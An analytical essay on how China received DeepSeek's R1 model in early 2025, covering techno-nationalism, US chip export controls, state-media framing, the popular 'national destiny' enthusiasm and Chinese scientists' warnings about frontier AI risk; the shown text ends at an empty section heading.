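# How China received DeepSeek: national pride, rapid adoption and the debate on AI safety

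## Chinese AI before January 2025: national technology and two meanings of safety

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that came close to the best American systems on problems that take several steps of reasoning, and made it free for anyone to download. Within weeks, Chinese officials, state media and much of the online public were celebrating the little-known firm's work as a national achievement, and government offices, hospitals and companies were hurrying to install the model. This reception has raised the questions of whether national pride left less room for the Chinese scientists who warn about the dangers of AI, and whether China came to hold its own version of the common American view that AI is a race one country has to win. Answering them requires looking at the years before R1, because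 pride in technology and worry about AI are both older in China than DeepSeek.

### Technology and national standing

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security, prosperity and standing depend on the technology it masters itself. Other countries, including the United States, have their own versions. In China it goes back at least to the 1950s. In *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism*, the former American official Feigenbaum (2017) finds that it has involved the same three beliefs ever since: technology is a source of national power, China is competing with foreigners for technology, and China must be able to make it at home.

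The founding case is the weapons programme that Chinese people call "Two Bombs, One Satellite". American threats of attack in the 1950s, and later the Soviet Union's decision to cut off weapons supplies, persuaded Mao Zedong and his colleagues that they had to end their dependence on foreigners. Though still very poor, China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. Feigenbaum describes how party and military leaders disagreed in 1961, during a famine, over whether to spend on conventional arms or on technology at the frontier. A secret report on Japan's technical progress swung the argument towards the frontier, and Mao backed catching up. Years later, a European scientist asked Deng Xiaoping why such an underdeveloped economy wanted a particle collider. Deng answered that without the bombs and the satellites, nobody could call China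 an influential great power.

School lessons and official media place such efforts in the longer story of the "century of humiliation", from the First Opium War of 1839–42 to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. In the usual telling, foreign powers could beat China because it had fallen behind in science and industry. *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, published by The Scholar's Stage, traces a refined version of this story, endorsed by Xi, in which history turns at a few rare moments. Wen Jiabao, premier until 2013, argued similarly that China had come late to the industrial and information revolutions and should not miss the one in energy, and leaders who reason this way will not want to miss AI either.

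This feeling also comes from people's own experience. The anthropologist Jun Zhang, writing for 360info, describes her fieldwork among urban professionals. A lawyer in Foshan had clients who made clothes and toys with "very little or no technology", and an engineer who dealt with solar and chip factories saw that their key technologies were "in foreign hands". Many professionals called what China earned this way *xuehan qian*, money from blood and sweat. They had learned the official story at school, and it fitted what they saw at work. Zhang found as much anxiety as pride in their techno-nationalism.

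### Chip controls, ChatGPT and a patriotic phone

Dependence on foreign technology became an urgent problem for Chinese AI on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced licence requirements for exports of advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set a "presumption of denial" for licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means, roughly, a denser and more capable chip). American officials cited weapons development, military modernisation and surveillance as reasons for the controls, and one also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

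Developers train large AI models on thousands of such chips at once, so in late 2022 the controls looked like a threat to the whole Chinese industry. They did less damage at first than people had feared. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes this to Chinese stockpiles and to new chips that the American designer Nvidia made to fit within the limits.

Less than two months after the controls, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, and many in the party believed that the country had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. ChatGPT ended that belief. More than a year after China began trying to respond, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (roughly, "Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba, still placed the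 United States ahead in both the technology and its industrial use. The Chinese economy was also struggling. Growth had dropped to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a time.

Meanwhile, in April 2023, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). The draft required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Scholars objected at round tables and in print, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly.

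The final rules, issued in July, were milder. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023) exempts research and in-house use, so the rules cover only services for the public. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Regulators also dropped a ban on profiling users and a duty to retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating illegal content, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final text, with the state's economic planners listed second.

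The legal scholar Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of the balance between regulation and innovation in these rules, calls the change an abrupt turn towards innovation. The rules did move in that direction, but the drafters also added duties, including better training data and formal agreements with registered users, which Guarini Global Law & Tech lists in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The internet regulator also kept control of political content. The Chinese AI scholar Zhang Linghan titled her analysis with a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Singer and Sheehan see the episode as part of a cycle in which Beijing loosens controls when it feels behind and tightens them when it feels strong.

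At the end of August 2023 Huawei put a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, on sale without warning. American sanctions had cut the telecoms company off from advanced chips in 2020. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China that week. The Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC, China's top chipmaker. The chip was well beyond the technological limit that Washington had set a year earlier.

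Chinese media immediately celebrated Huawei's new phone. The state-backed newspaper Global Times said in an editorial that America's "extreme suppression" had failed. On the social platform Weibo, an account with ties to a state television station posted a photograph of US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, watermarked as taken with the phone, and the topic drew more than 200 million views, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral. Global Times also repeated a joke that the phone was the "best souvenir" Raimondo could take home. Raimondo told a Senate committee that the reports about the phone's chip were "incredibly disturbing", according to Fortune's *Why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei smartphone incredibly disturbing* (2023).

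Analysts were less enthusiastic. In *Tech war*, the South China Morning Post quoted Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, who thought the phone was embarrassing for the Commerce Department but "more of a symbolic victory", with a chip still a few years behind the best. The newspaper also noted that Huawei would not discuss where the chip came from, and that a number of articles taking the phone apart had disappeared from Chinese social media. Readers in China therefore lost some of the technical detail they could have used to judge the achievement state outlets were celebrating.

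### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, having made his money with High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades by algorithm. The company started with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, stockpiled before American export controls took effect, according to a commentary in NUS BizBeat. From the beginning it released open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) so that anyone could run a copy on their own machines.

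In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model. In January it released R1, which it had built from V3 by rewarding the model for correct answers until it learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before replying. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 and kept its parameters secret. Within months, and under export controls, DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models and made R1's parameters freely available.

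The reported cost added to the astonishment. NUS BizBeat wrote of "a mere US$6 million investment", which makes the model sound cheaper than it was. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the computing for the final training run at about $5.6 million and expressly excluded earlier research and experiments. The company also relied on American technology, training V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fit within the 2022 limits. NUS BizBeat's comparison with the Mate 60 is fair, since SMIC had made Huawei's "homegrown" processor on Dutch machines bought before the rules tightened. Both products were real engineering achievements, but they didn't prove that China could do without foreign equipment.

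### Anquan, and the scientists who warned

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", which causes much confusion about Chinese AI policy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the word can cover the risk of people losing control of a powerful system, protection against hackers, and keeping a chatbot away from forbidden political subjects. When the internet regulator began to require *anquan* evaluations of algorithms in 2022, its main aim was to stop the spread of sensitive content. Party leaders had for years asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan takes this to have meant national security and Chinese control over the technology. The slogan that Zhang Linghan borrowed, literally "not developing is the greatest *un-anquan*", uses the same word, which lets officials present speed as a form of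 safety.

Frontier AI safety had advocates in China well before DeepSeek. The term refers to work on severe risks from the most capable models, such as loss of human control or help with weapons. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who had lectured the Politburo on AI, and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-wrote a paper with five others on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in all areas. They warned that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that without countermeasures the outcome would be catastrophic. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in the newsletter Logogram, describes the paper as early and important but muddled, for instance because it uses "consciousness" to mean two quite different things.

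Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the most influential person on the list. He holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and trained many founders of Chinese AI companies. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the science ministry. They warned that unchecked AI could result in human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao also signed joint statements with Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, proposed red lines that developers should not cross, and the head of the Chinese model company Zhipu also signed it.

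Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he had a commercial reason to say it. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, though his own academy has produced little safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced a lot. At a conference in July 2024, its new director, Zhou Bowen, argued alongside Yao that research urgently needed to shift towards safety, while Gao called general AI a distant possibility. The leading companies published little on safety.

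Officials moved more slowly, and their motives are harder to judge. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 included the principle that AI must always remain under human control. Weeks later, a Chinese vice-minister signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a British summit. Sheehan points out that Beijing gave up nothing by signing and kept its place in the discussions. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about safety, but the Chinese sent mainly diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

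The strongest official signal came in July 2024, from the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years. Its decision called for China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The position of this clause helps show what *anquan* means here. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity, while the content of generative AI is dealt with elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the drafters had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. They did not settle which dangers. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the party newspaper People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. By the end of the year a group of Chinese companies had announced safety commitments, but the government had not set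 up a safety institute like those in London and Washington.

### How far outsiders can know Chinese opinion

The party directs the state media, and platforms delete posts, so a foreign reader of Weibo sees only the opinions that remain. The missing Mate 60 articles show that good news is removed as well. View counts are also a poor guide to opinion, because 200 million views means that people opened a topic 200 million times, not that they agreed with it. People who post are not a representative sample of the population, and anyone who thought the phone overrated had good reason to keep quiet. Yinan He, a political scientist whom Bloomberg asked about the phone, took the online fervour as a sign that the public was mostly "buying the government's narrative", but the fervour is too weak as evidence to support that conclusion.

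Official documents and state media are good evidence of what leaders want people to believe and do, but weak evidence of what people believe. Fieldwork like Jun Zhang's can reveal sincere feeling, but it covers few people, most of them urban and educated. Surveys reach many more people, but respondents may give the safe answer, so a change between two rounds of the same survey is probably more informative than the level in either. Conduct is often better evidence than words, since the buyers who queued outside Huawei's usually quiet shops were spending 6,999 yuan of their own money. But an official who installs a model with public funds may only be trying to please a superior.

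Statements by experts need the most careful interpretation. Logogram argues that well-placed scientists avoid contradicting the party, and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom to speak on questions the leadership has not settled, such as frontier AI risk before 2025. The newsletter points out that most Chinese remarks on AI risk were in Chinese, often in speeches to wholly Chinese audiences, and that nobody promoted them abroad. This is a convincing answer to foreigners who suspect that the remarks are a show for them. Vanity is more likely to distort what experts say, and Logogram concedes that some speak up mainly to join a global class of farsighted technologists.

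Silence is even harder to interpret. A scientist who spoke of catastrophe in 2023 and stopped in 2025 may have changed his mind or may have sensed that the subject was no longer welcome, and observers abroad cannot tell which. The closest thing to a test is to compare what the same people published in Chinese before and after R1.

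## January and February 2025: the meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and the state media's account

### The premier's symposium

On the afternoon of 20 January 2025, Liang Wenfeng was one of nine people who gave Premier Li Qiang their opinions on a draft of the Government Work Report. The premier reads this report, the main annual policy statement, to the national legislature in March, after asking experts, business people and others to comment on a draft each winter. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, DeepSeek had released R1 at about noon, and Liang left straight afterwards for Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing.

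Liang was the only speaker from a company that builds large language models. Two speakers, Wei Hongxing of the manufacturer AUBO and the engineer Chen Xuedong, came from robotics. The others were Ren Shaobo, party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang earned both his degrees; Liu Jun of the state bank ICBC; Chen Hongyan, a librarian who specialises in preserving ancient books; Du Bin, deputy director of a leading Beijing hospital; the Olympic gymnast Zou Jingyuan; and Zhang Hui. Geopolitechs describes Zhang as a director of the Bank of China, but ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* identifies him as dean of economics at Peking University, which seems more likely because the panel already included a banker.

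The evening news on the state broadcaster CCTV reported the meeting in the usual way, listing the nine speakers by name. It summed up their contributions in two sentences, which said that the achievements of the past year had been hard to win and that the guests had suggestions for the next one. Most of the item covered the premier's own remarks on fiscal policy, reform and innovation. The English version from the state news agency, Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), named none of the guests. The pictures attracted more attention than the text, because Liang avoided publicity and few photographs of him were in circulation. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile on Fidelity's news page, describes him as a youthful figure among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state companies. ChinaTalk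 quotes a Chinese reporter who thought that Liang could have passed for a student representative and that he took great care of his skin.

ChinaTalk interpreted the invitation as political recognition of DeepSeek's importance to Chinese AI, which is reasonable, but the meeting itself is routine. Li Qiang's predecessor heard nine such guests in January 2018, as China's State Council (2018) reported, and Li held another round on 19 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026). Liang was also not the first AI executive to attend. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, spoke at the same event on 23 January 2024 with seven others, including the swimmer Zhang Yufei. The Chinese report in Science and Technology Daily (2024) attributes almost the same remark about hard-won achievements to those guests. In 2025, officials therefore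 gave a small research company the kind of place that had gone to the head of an internet giant a year earlier.

The organisers had probably also chosen Liang before DeepSeek was famous. R1 was a few hours old when the meeting began. DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the American think tank CSIS, and American technology shares fell sharply that day. The official reports do not give the date of the invitation, but organisers are unlikely to pick a premier's guests on the morning of the meeting. They already had reasons to invite Liang. In May 2024 DeepSeek had priced its V2 model at one yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). Alibaba's cloud division responded by cutting some of its own prices by up to 97 per cent, according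 to Deutsche Welle (2025), and DeepSeek released V3 in December. The invitation is therefore good evidence that officials already took DeepSeek seriously, but not that they had sponsored the company or foresaw the reaction to R1.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at CSIS, thought R1 was deliberately released on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. In his view, Beijing wanted people to conclude that export controls do not work and that America no longer leads the world in AI. UTS's *DeepSeek*, a report on the University of Technology Sydney's website, quotes him. The message suited the Chinese government. But the coincidence is weak evidence of who chose the day or why, since the release also came just over a week before the Lunar New Year holiday and a few hours before Liang's meeting with the premier.

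### Xi Jinping and the private companies

On the morning of 17 February Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing. Six of them spoke: Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the farming group New Hope, Yu Renrong of the chip company Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree and Lei Jun of the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang did not speak, and the official report, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), does not mention him, but he was visible in the television footage. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* places him in the front row, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent, the founder of the battery maker CATL and the chairman of a dairy company. CGTN (2025), the state's international broadcaster, identified him in the footage as the man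 from the "latest rising AI star".

In *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, an article for Fortune, Gordon (2025) reported that Chinese commentators drew up seating charts of the symposium to work out which companies the leadership favoured most. Beforehand, they had mainly wondered whether Jack Ma would attend. He had largely stayed out of public view since November 2020, when the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Over the following two years, regulators targeted much of the internet industry, including the ride-hailing company Didi. Analysts therefore called the symposium a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, though Gordon notes that officials had ended it years earlier.

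Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) counted the symposium as the first of its kind since 2018. Xi had also met business leaders in July 2020, but that group included executives of state-owned firms and foreign investors. In 2018 he had told private entrepreneurs that they were "our own people". In 2025 he assured them that their difficulties were temporary and promised fairer access to markets and loans, payment of overdue bills and an end to arbitrary fines. He also asked them to be patriotic, obey the law and accept the party's view of the economy. Around the same day, the Supreme People's Court published six cases that protected companies' reputations, and the legislature's leaders added a draft private-sector law to the following week's agenda.

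RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, concluded from Liang's attendance that Beijing had placed AI at the core of its national strategy. The guest list is weak evidence for this, since it also included makers of animal feed and infant formula. The obvious purpose was to encourage private business in general, at a time when Chinese consumers were spending cautiously and Trump had just imposed a 10 per cent tariff. Gordon quotes Larry Hu, an economist at the bank Macquarie, who thought Beijing was becoming more pro-business because another trade war was coming. Still, Liang's presence at the February meeting is better evidence of official favour than his invitation to speak in January, even though he did not speak in February. By 17 February the organisers knew how famous DeepSeek was, and they seated him where he would be on camera.

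### The state media on DeepSeek

The state media had meanwhile begun to explain what DeepSeek's success meant. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) introduced Liang to CGTN's foreign audience on 27 January. An editor's note called Liang and DeepSeek a "mysterious force from the East", in quotation marks but without attribution. The photograph above the article showed Liang speaking at the premier's symposium. CGTN was using the meeting to establish his importance, although Xinhua's English report on it a week earlier had left out his name.

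The next day, during the New Year holiday, the party's publicity department in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, published a commentary on its WeChat account. Xi ran the province from 2002 to 2007, and the account has a national readership. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025) translates the piece in full. The commentary makes nearly every argument that other official outlets would make in February: American export controls had failed, young people had done the work, and China was sharing its technology while American companies kept theirs closed.

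The argument about export controls was the most popular. Washington called its policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. The Zhejiang officials wrote that such containment could not halt Chinese progress. On 5 February, Global Times' *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025) went further and described a paradox of "sanctions driving innovation", in which the chip ban had forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. The newspaper's former editor Hu Xijin, one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, had written on Weibo on 28 January that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech" and put an "explosive question mark" over the American habit of spending enormous sums on AI development. Both quotations are from a Bloomberg report, Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek's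 feat, gloat about US chip curbs*. Hu also enjoyed sharing an answer in which DeepSeek's own chatbot gave six reasons for the fall in Nvidia's shares and denied having anything to do with it.

Scientists made similar claims. The computer scientist Li Guojie (2025) wrote *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (roughly, "Reflections on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek") in *Science and Technology Review*. He noted that Nvidia had lost 17 per cent of its value, or $589 billion, in a day, and argued that DeepSeek had destroyed two superstitions: that vast computing power is the only way to develop AI, and that whoever makes the best chips will dominate it. Chinese companies, he wrote, had gone from chasing others to rewriting the rules. In March the foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the argument at a press conference, saying, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough." Nover, in *How DeepSeek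 changed China's AI ambitions*, quotes him comparing Chinese science to Nezha, a hero of myth who soars into the heavens.

The argument is partly right. The controls did not stop DeepSeek, and scarcity probably pushed its engineers towards efficiency. They designed V3 so that each token passes through only a small part of the model, and they found a way to compress the model's working memory. Together, these techniques save a lot of computing. (The Zhejiang officials seem to have meant the first technique when they wrote, incorrectly, that DeepSeek sorts its data into categories before training.) Some American analysts agreed with the general point. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, and Hotham (2025), in *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*, reported the same suspicion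 for the news agency AFP.

R1's success did not prove that chip controls are futile, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which were legal to export until October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treats this as an American mistake, since the H800 matched the performance of the banned H100. According to RAND, the Commerce Department noticed the problem within a month but took another eleven months to fix it. If the controls had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the 2022 rules had a large loophole, but it doesn't show what better rules would have done. Neither the Zhejiang officials nor Global Times told readers that the early rules had permitted these chips. The officials also presented the $5.576 million for V3's final training run as the cost of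 pre-training R1. Geopolitechs called this "merely the tip of the iceberg" and reported that DeepSeek was short of chips for larger models.

The claim about home-grown talent had better support. According to the Zhejiang commentary, more than half of the team were born after 1995 and three-quarters after 1990. Deutsche Welle described the staff as mainly young graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities. On 25 February, in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, an interview with the overseas edition of People's Daily, Yao Xu (2025) credited local talent and open-source publishing with breaking the "logic of computing power monopoly". The Zhejiang officials concluded from the team's youth that institutions should give young scientists more responsibility and make it easier for them to move between universities and companies. This is mild criticism of how Chinese research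 usually works, though a reader could easily miss it among the congratulations.

Because DeepSeek's models were open, the state media could present a Chinese success as a gift to everybody. The Zhejiang officials contrasted foreign companies, which they said were closing their models to raise profits and share prices, with Chinese ones that chose to publish. They quoted an Nvidia scientist, Jim Fan, who had written that a non-American company was keeping OpenAI's original mission alive. In the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Yu (2025), in *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, credited China with a "leading role in the global democratization of AI" and cited R1's popularity on the American platform Hugging Face. The contrast with the United States was real but oversimplified, since the American company Meta had also been releasing open-weight models, as Nover points out.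 ChinaTalk had written in January that it was still unclear how Chinese regulators felt about open models. DeepSeek had made its own decision to publish, but within a month official writers were treating openness as a national characteristic.

State media relied heavily on American sources for these claims. Xinhua (2025) cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called R1 an "impressive model", as well as Fan and Hugging Face. Global Times cited the economist Tyler Cowen and the head of Microsoft. Foreign praise was useful because Chinese readers know that their own newspapers will praise Chinese products in any case.

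The official tone was often surprisingly calm. One Chinese commentator compared the release of R1 to the attack on Pearl Harbor (Sun and Zhang, 2025), but the Zhejiang officials complained about people who declare China "light-years ahead" one week and "decades behind" the next. Global Times ended its editorial by proposing that China and the United States work together on ethical standards for AI, data rules and dealing with cyberattacks. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, published in the state newspaper China Daily on 12 February, Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's model about the comparison with the Soviet satellite of 1957. The model responded with advice to stay calm and not be swayed by labels. Official writers had little need to boast, since the app charts and share prices already showed DeepSeek's impact, and the calls for cooperation also served China's obvious interest in having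 the chip controls lifted.

### Liang's own words

Liang gave no new interviews, so journalists went back to the two substantial ones he had given in 2023 and 2024, both to Waves (*Anyong* in Chinese), a brand of the technology news company 36Kr. Zhao printed a selection in Chinese and English, under headings such as "On China's role in AI development". The best-known line is that China's AI can't be in the position of following forever. Liang had explained that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two people often mentioned.

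This appealed to an official broadcaster because it matched the old techno-nationalist belief that China must be able to make important technology at home, and after R1 it sounded like a promise that Liang had kept. When he said it in 2024, however, he was criticizing Chinese technology companies, which were used to taking foreign inventions and scaling them up quickly. Zhao's selection included some of that criticism. Liang thought that China undervalued its best people because it did so little of the difficult, original work that would get them noticed. He attributed Nvidia's lead to the joint efforts of the whole Western technical community, and said that Chinese chips often failed because no such community supported them.

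Several of Liang's opinions fitted the official account badly. State media admired DeepSeek above all for being cheap, but he had told Waves that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, and that OpenAI had burned a lot of money. He also wanted as little management as possible. He was talking about running a laboratory, but his advice is hard to reconcile with a government that sets targets for whole industries. The Zhejiang officials praised DeepSeek's cooperation with Tencent's cloud business as proof that nobody innovates alone, but Liang doubted that China's technology giants, with their high costs and orders from the top, were suited to the future of AI.

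Liang differed most from the state media's account on the purpose of the work. "Our goal is still to go for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), he said in July 2024, and he thought that a humanlike intelligence might emerge from language models. He admitted that there might be no commercial reason to pursue it. Zhao included this ambition, but neither the Zhejiang commentary nor the Global Times editorial mentions general intelligence. The Zhejiang officials looked forward to new industries, long-term investment and more successful start-ups in their province. Liang also described openness as a cultural practice, not a business one, and expected it to win soft power for the company that practised it, whereas official writers claimed that benefit for the country.

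Zhao's selection leaves out a remark from the 2024 interview that would have undermined the argument about export controls. Liang told Waves that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. The remark is compatible with the claim that scarcity encouraged efficient engineering, but it contradicts the impression that the controls no longer mattered. Liang was not available to repeat the point. On 28 February, a CGTN reporter near DeepSeek's building in Hangzhou told viewers that the company had reached 22 million daily users, but that its staff still couldn't talk to her about their latest products (Liu, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

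## The New Year holiday of 2025: national destiny and the public celebration

### Guoyun

Many Chinese used the word *guoyun* for DeepSeek that winter. It combines *guo*, a country or state, with *yun*, fate or luck, and is usually translated as "national destiny". In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Afra traces the word to the old belief that the fate of a state followed patterns in the heavens and that dynasties rose and fell in cycles. Emperors employed court astrologers and consulted the *I Ching*, an ancient book of divination. Afra had known *guoyun* mainly from costume dramas until it began to appear in her social media feed.

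Politicians also use the word, without its astrological meaning. In May 2018 Xi Jinping told a conference of China's leading scientists that "reform concerns national destiny", and that science and technology needed continuous reform more than any other field. Afra sees this as a careful blend of traditional ideas and modern government. That may be reading too much into it, since *guoyun* here means little more than the country's future. But the speech shows that the word was respectable, and that Xi had connected it with technology, years before DeepSeek existed.

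Feng Ji co-founded the studio Game Science and produced *Black Myth: Wukong*, a Chinese game that had been a hit around the world. He wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be a technological achievement of *guoyun* level. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* translates this as an achievement "that can change a nation's fortune". "So lucky! So happy!" Feng added, and he was especially pleased that the breakthrough came from "a pure Chinese company". Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security firm Qihoo 360, then described DeepSeek as a key member of a Chinese team of "AI Avengers" facing the United States.

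Feng had written "may", and some headline writers kept his doubt. Afra quotes one who asked whether DeepSeek was "a breakthrough of national destiny" and another who asked whether it could "really change the nation's destiny". Weibo users were less cautious. On the evening of 27 January, as American technology shares were falling, four of the site's ten most popular topics were about DeepSeek, according to The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment*. One hashtag, "DeepSeek overturns the US stocks overnight", had tens of millions of views, according to McCarthy's CNN article *China celebrates DeepSeek's breakout AI success as tech race heats up*.

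Many of the comments were festive. UTS quotes a Weibo user who called DeepSeek "the best new year gift" and wished the motherland prosperity and strength. Fiona Zhou, a technology worker in Shenzhen, found her feed suddenly full of posts about "the glory of made-in-China". Others were angry. After DeepSeek reported a large cyberattack and limited registration to Chinese phone numbers, a hashtag circulated blaming American internet addresses, and one user wrote that the United States was desperate and resorted to underhand tactics when it could not win. ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025) collected these reactions along with those of scholars and investors. Liu Dian of Fudan University predicted a new world order. Sun Jiaxu, who manages an internet fund and so has an interest in confidence that raises the price of its holdings, said that DeepSeek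 had made China a global leader in AI.

Most people who saw these posts had probably not yet used the model. ThePrint cites Chinese estimates that the app had been downloaded a little over three million times by 26 January. Li Guojie later wrote that DeepSeek had added more than 100 million users in seven days, a world record. If both figures are roughly right, many Chinese people heard that DeepSeek had frightened Wall Street before they tried it themselves.

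### A reply that Liang never wrote

On New Year's Eve, 28 January, a fake reply to the talk of national destiny began to circulate under Liang Wenfeng's name. In it, "Liang" said that DeepSeek was only standing on the shoulders of giants and had added "a few more screws" to the structure of Chinese language models. He said the real national destiny was "a group of stubborn fools using code as bricks and algorithms as steel". Many people believed the reply was real and passed it on.

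Afra was struck that the reply contained no "wolf warrior" rhetoric, a combative style of nationalism named after a series of action films. She thought it spread because it showed the humility and persistence people hoped to find in Chinese technologists. The popularity of a forgery is fairly good evidence for this, since people tend to share words they would like a hero to have said. The reply was still patriotic. The supposed Liang accepted that China had a destiny and credited it to hard-working engineers, so readers could feel proud without boasting.

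The fake was convincing partly because the real Liang did talk modestly. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (Sun, 2025) quotes interviews in which he said that innovations like DeepSeek's happen in the United States all the time, and that Americans were surprised only because a Chinese company had joined their game as an innovator. He also admitted that the world's top 50 people in AI might not be in China. But he criticized Chinese technology companies in the interviews too, which the forger left out. Sun, a media scholar in Sydney, did not think Liang sounded like someone who wanted to be the poster child for a national project.

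Journalists and bloggers told similar stories about Liang Wenfeng. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, presented his career as a story of "technological idealism" without outside investors, and repeated a joke that DeepSeek had become the real OpenAI. *What kind of person is DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng?*, a recollection of his university years posted on the forum LessWrong, compares him to a martial-arts novel character who is too absorbed in what he does to think of fame. It also praises him as an educated young man who changed his own destiny, which is a more individual idea than *guoyun*.

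Because so little was known about Liang and his staff, people also invented things. The Taiwan FactCheck Center examined several "team photos" of DeepSeek and found that AI had generated them, citing a woman with a single nostril and an incorrect company logo. Many internet users also visited a dormant Weibo account, "Program Little Prince", after somebody claimed it had been Liang's. According to The Standard's *Alleged old account of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng draws online attention*, it contained mainly photos of landscapes and outdoor trips, many from Tibet.

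Some admirers travelled to Mililing, Liang's home village in a remote part of southern Guangdong. In *From gifted student to AI hero*, the reporter Coco Feng (2025) describes hundreds of visitors arriving each day early in 2025. Afra says the holiday visitors to the family home included masters of *feng shui*, the traditional art of judging whether a site is lucky, who wanted to study the house.

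### Fortune-telling, a film and dancing robots

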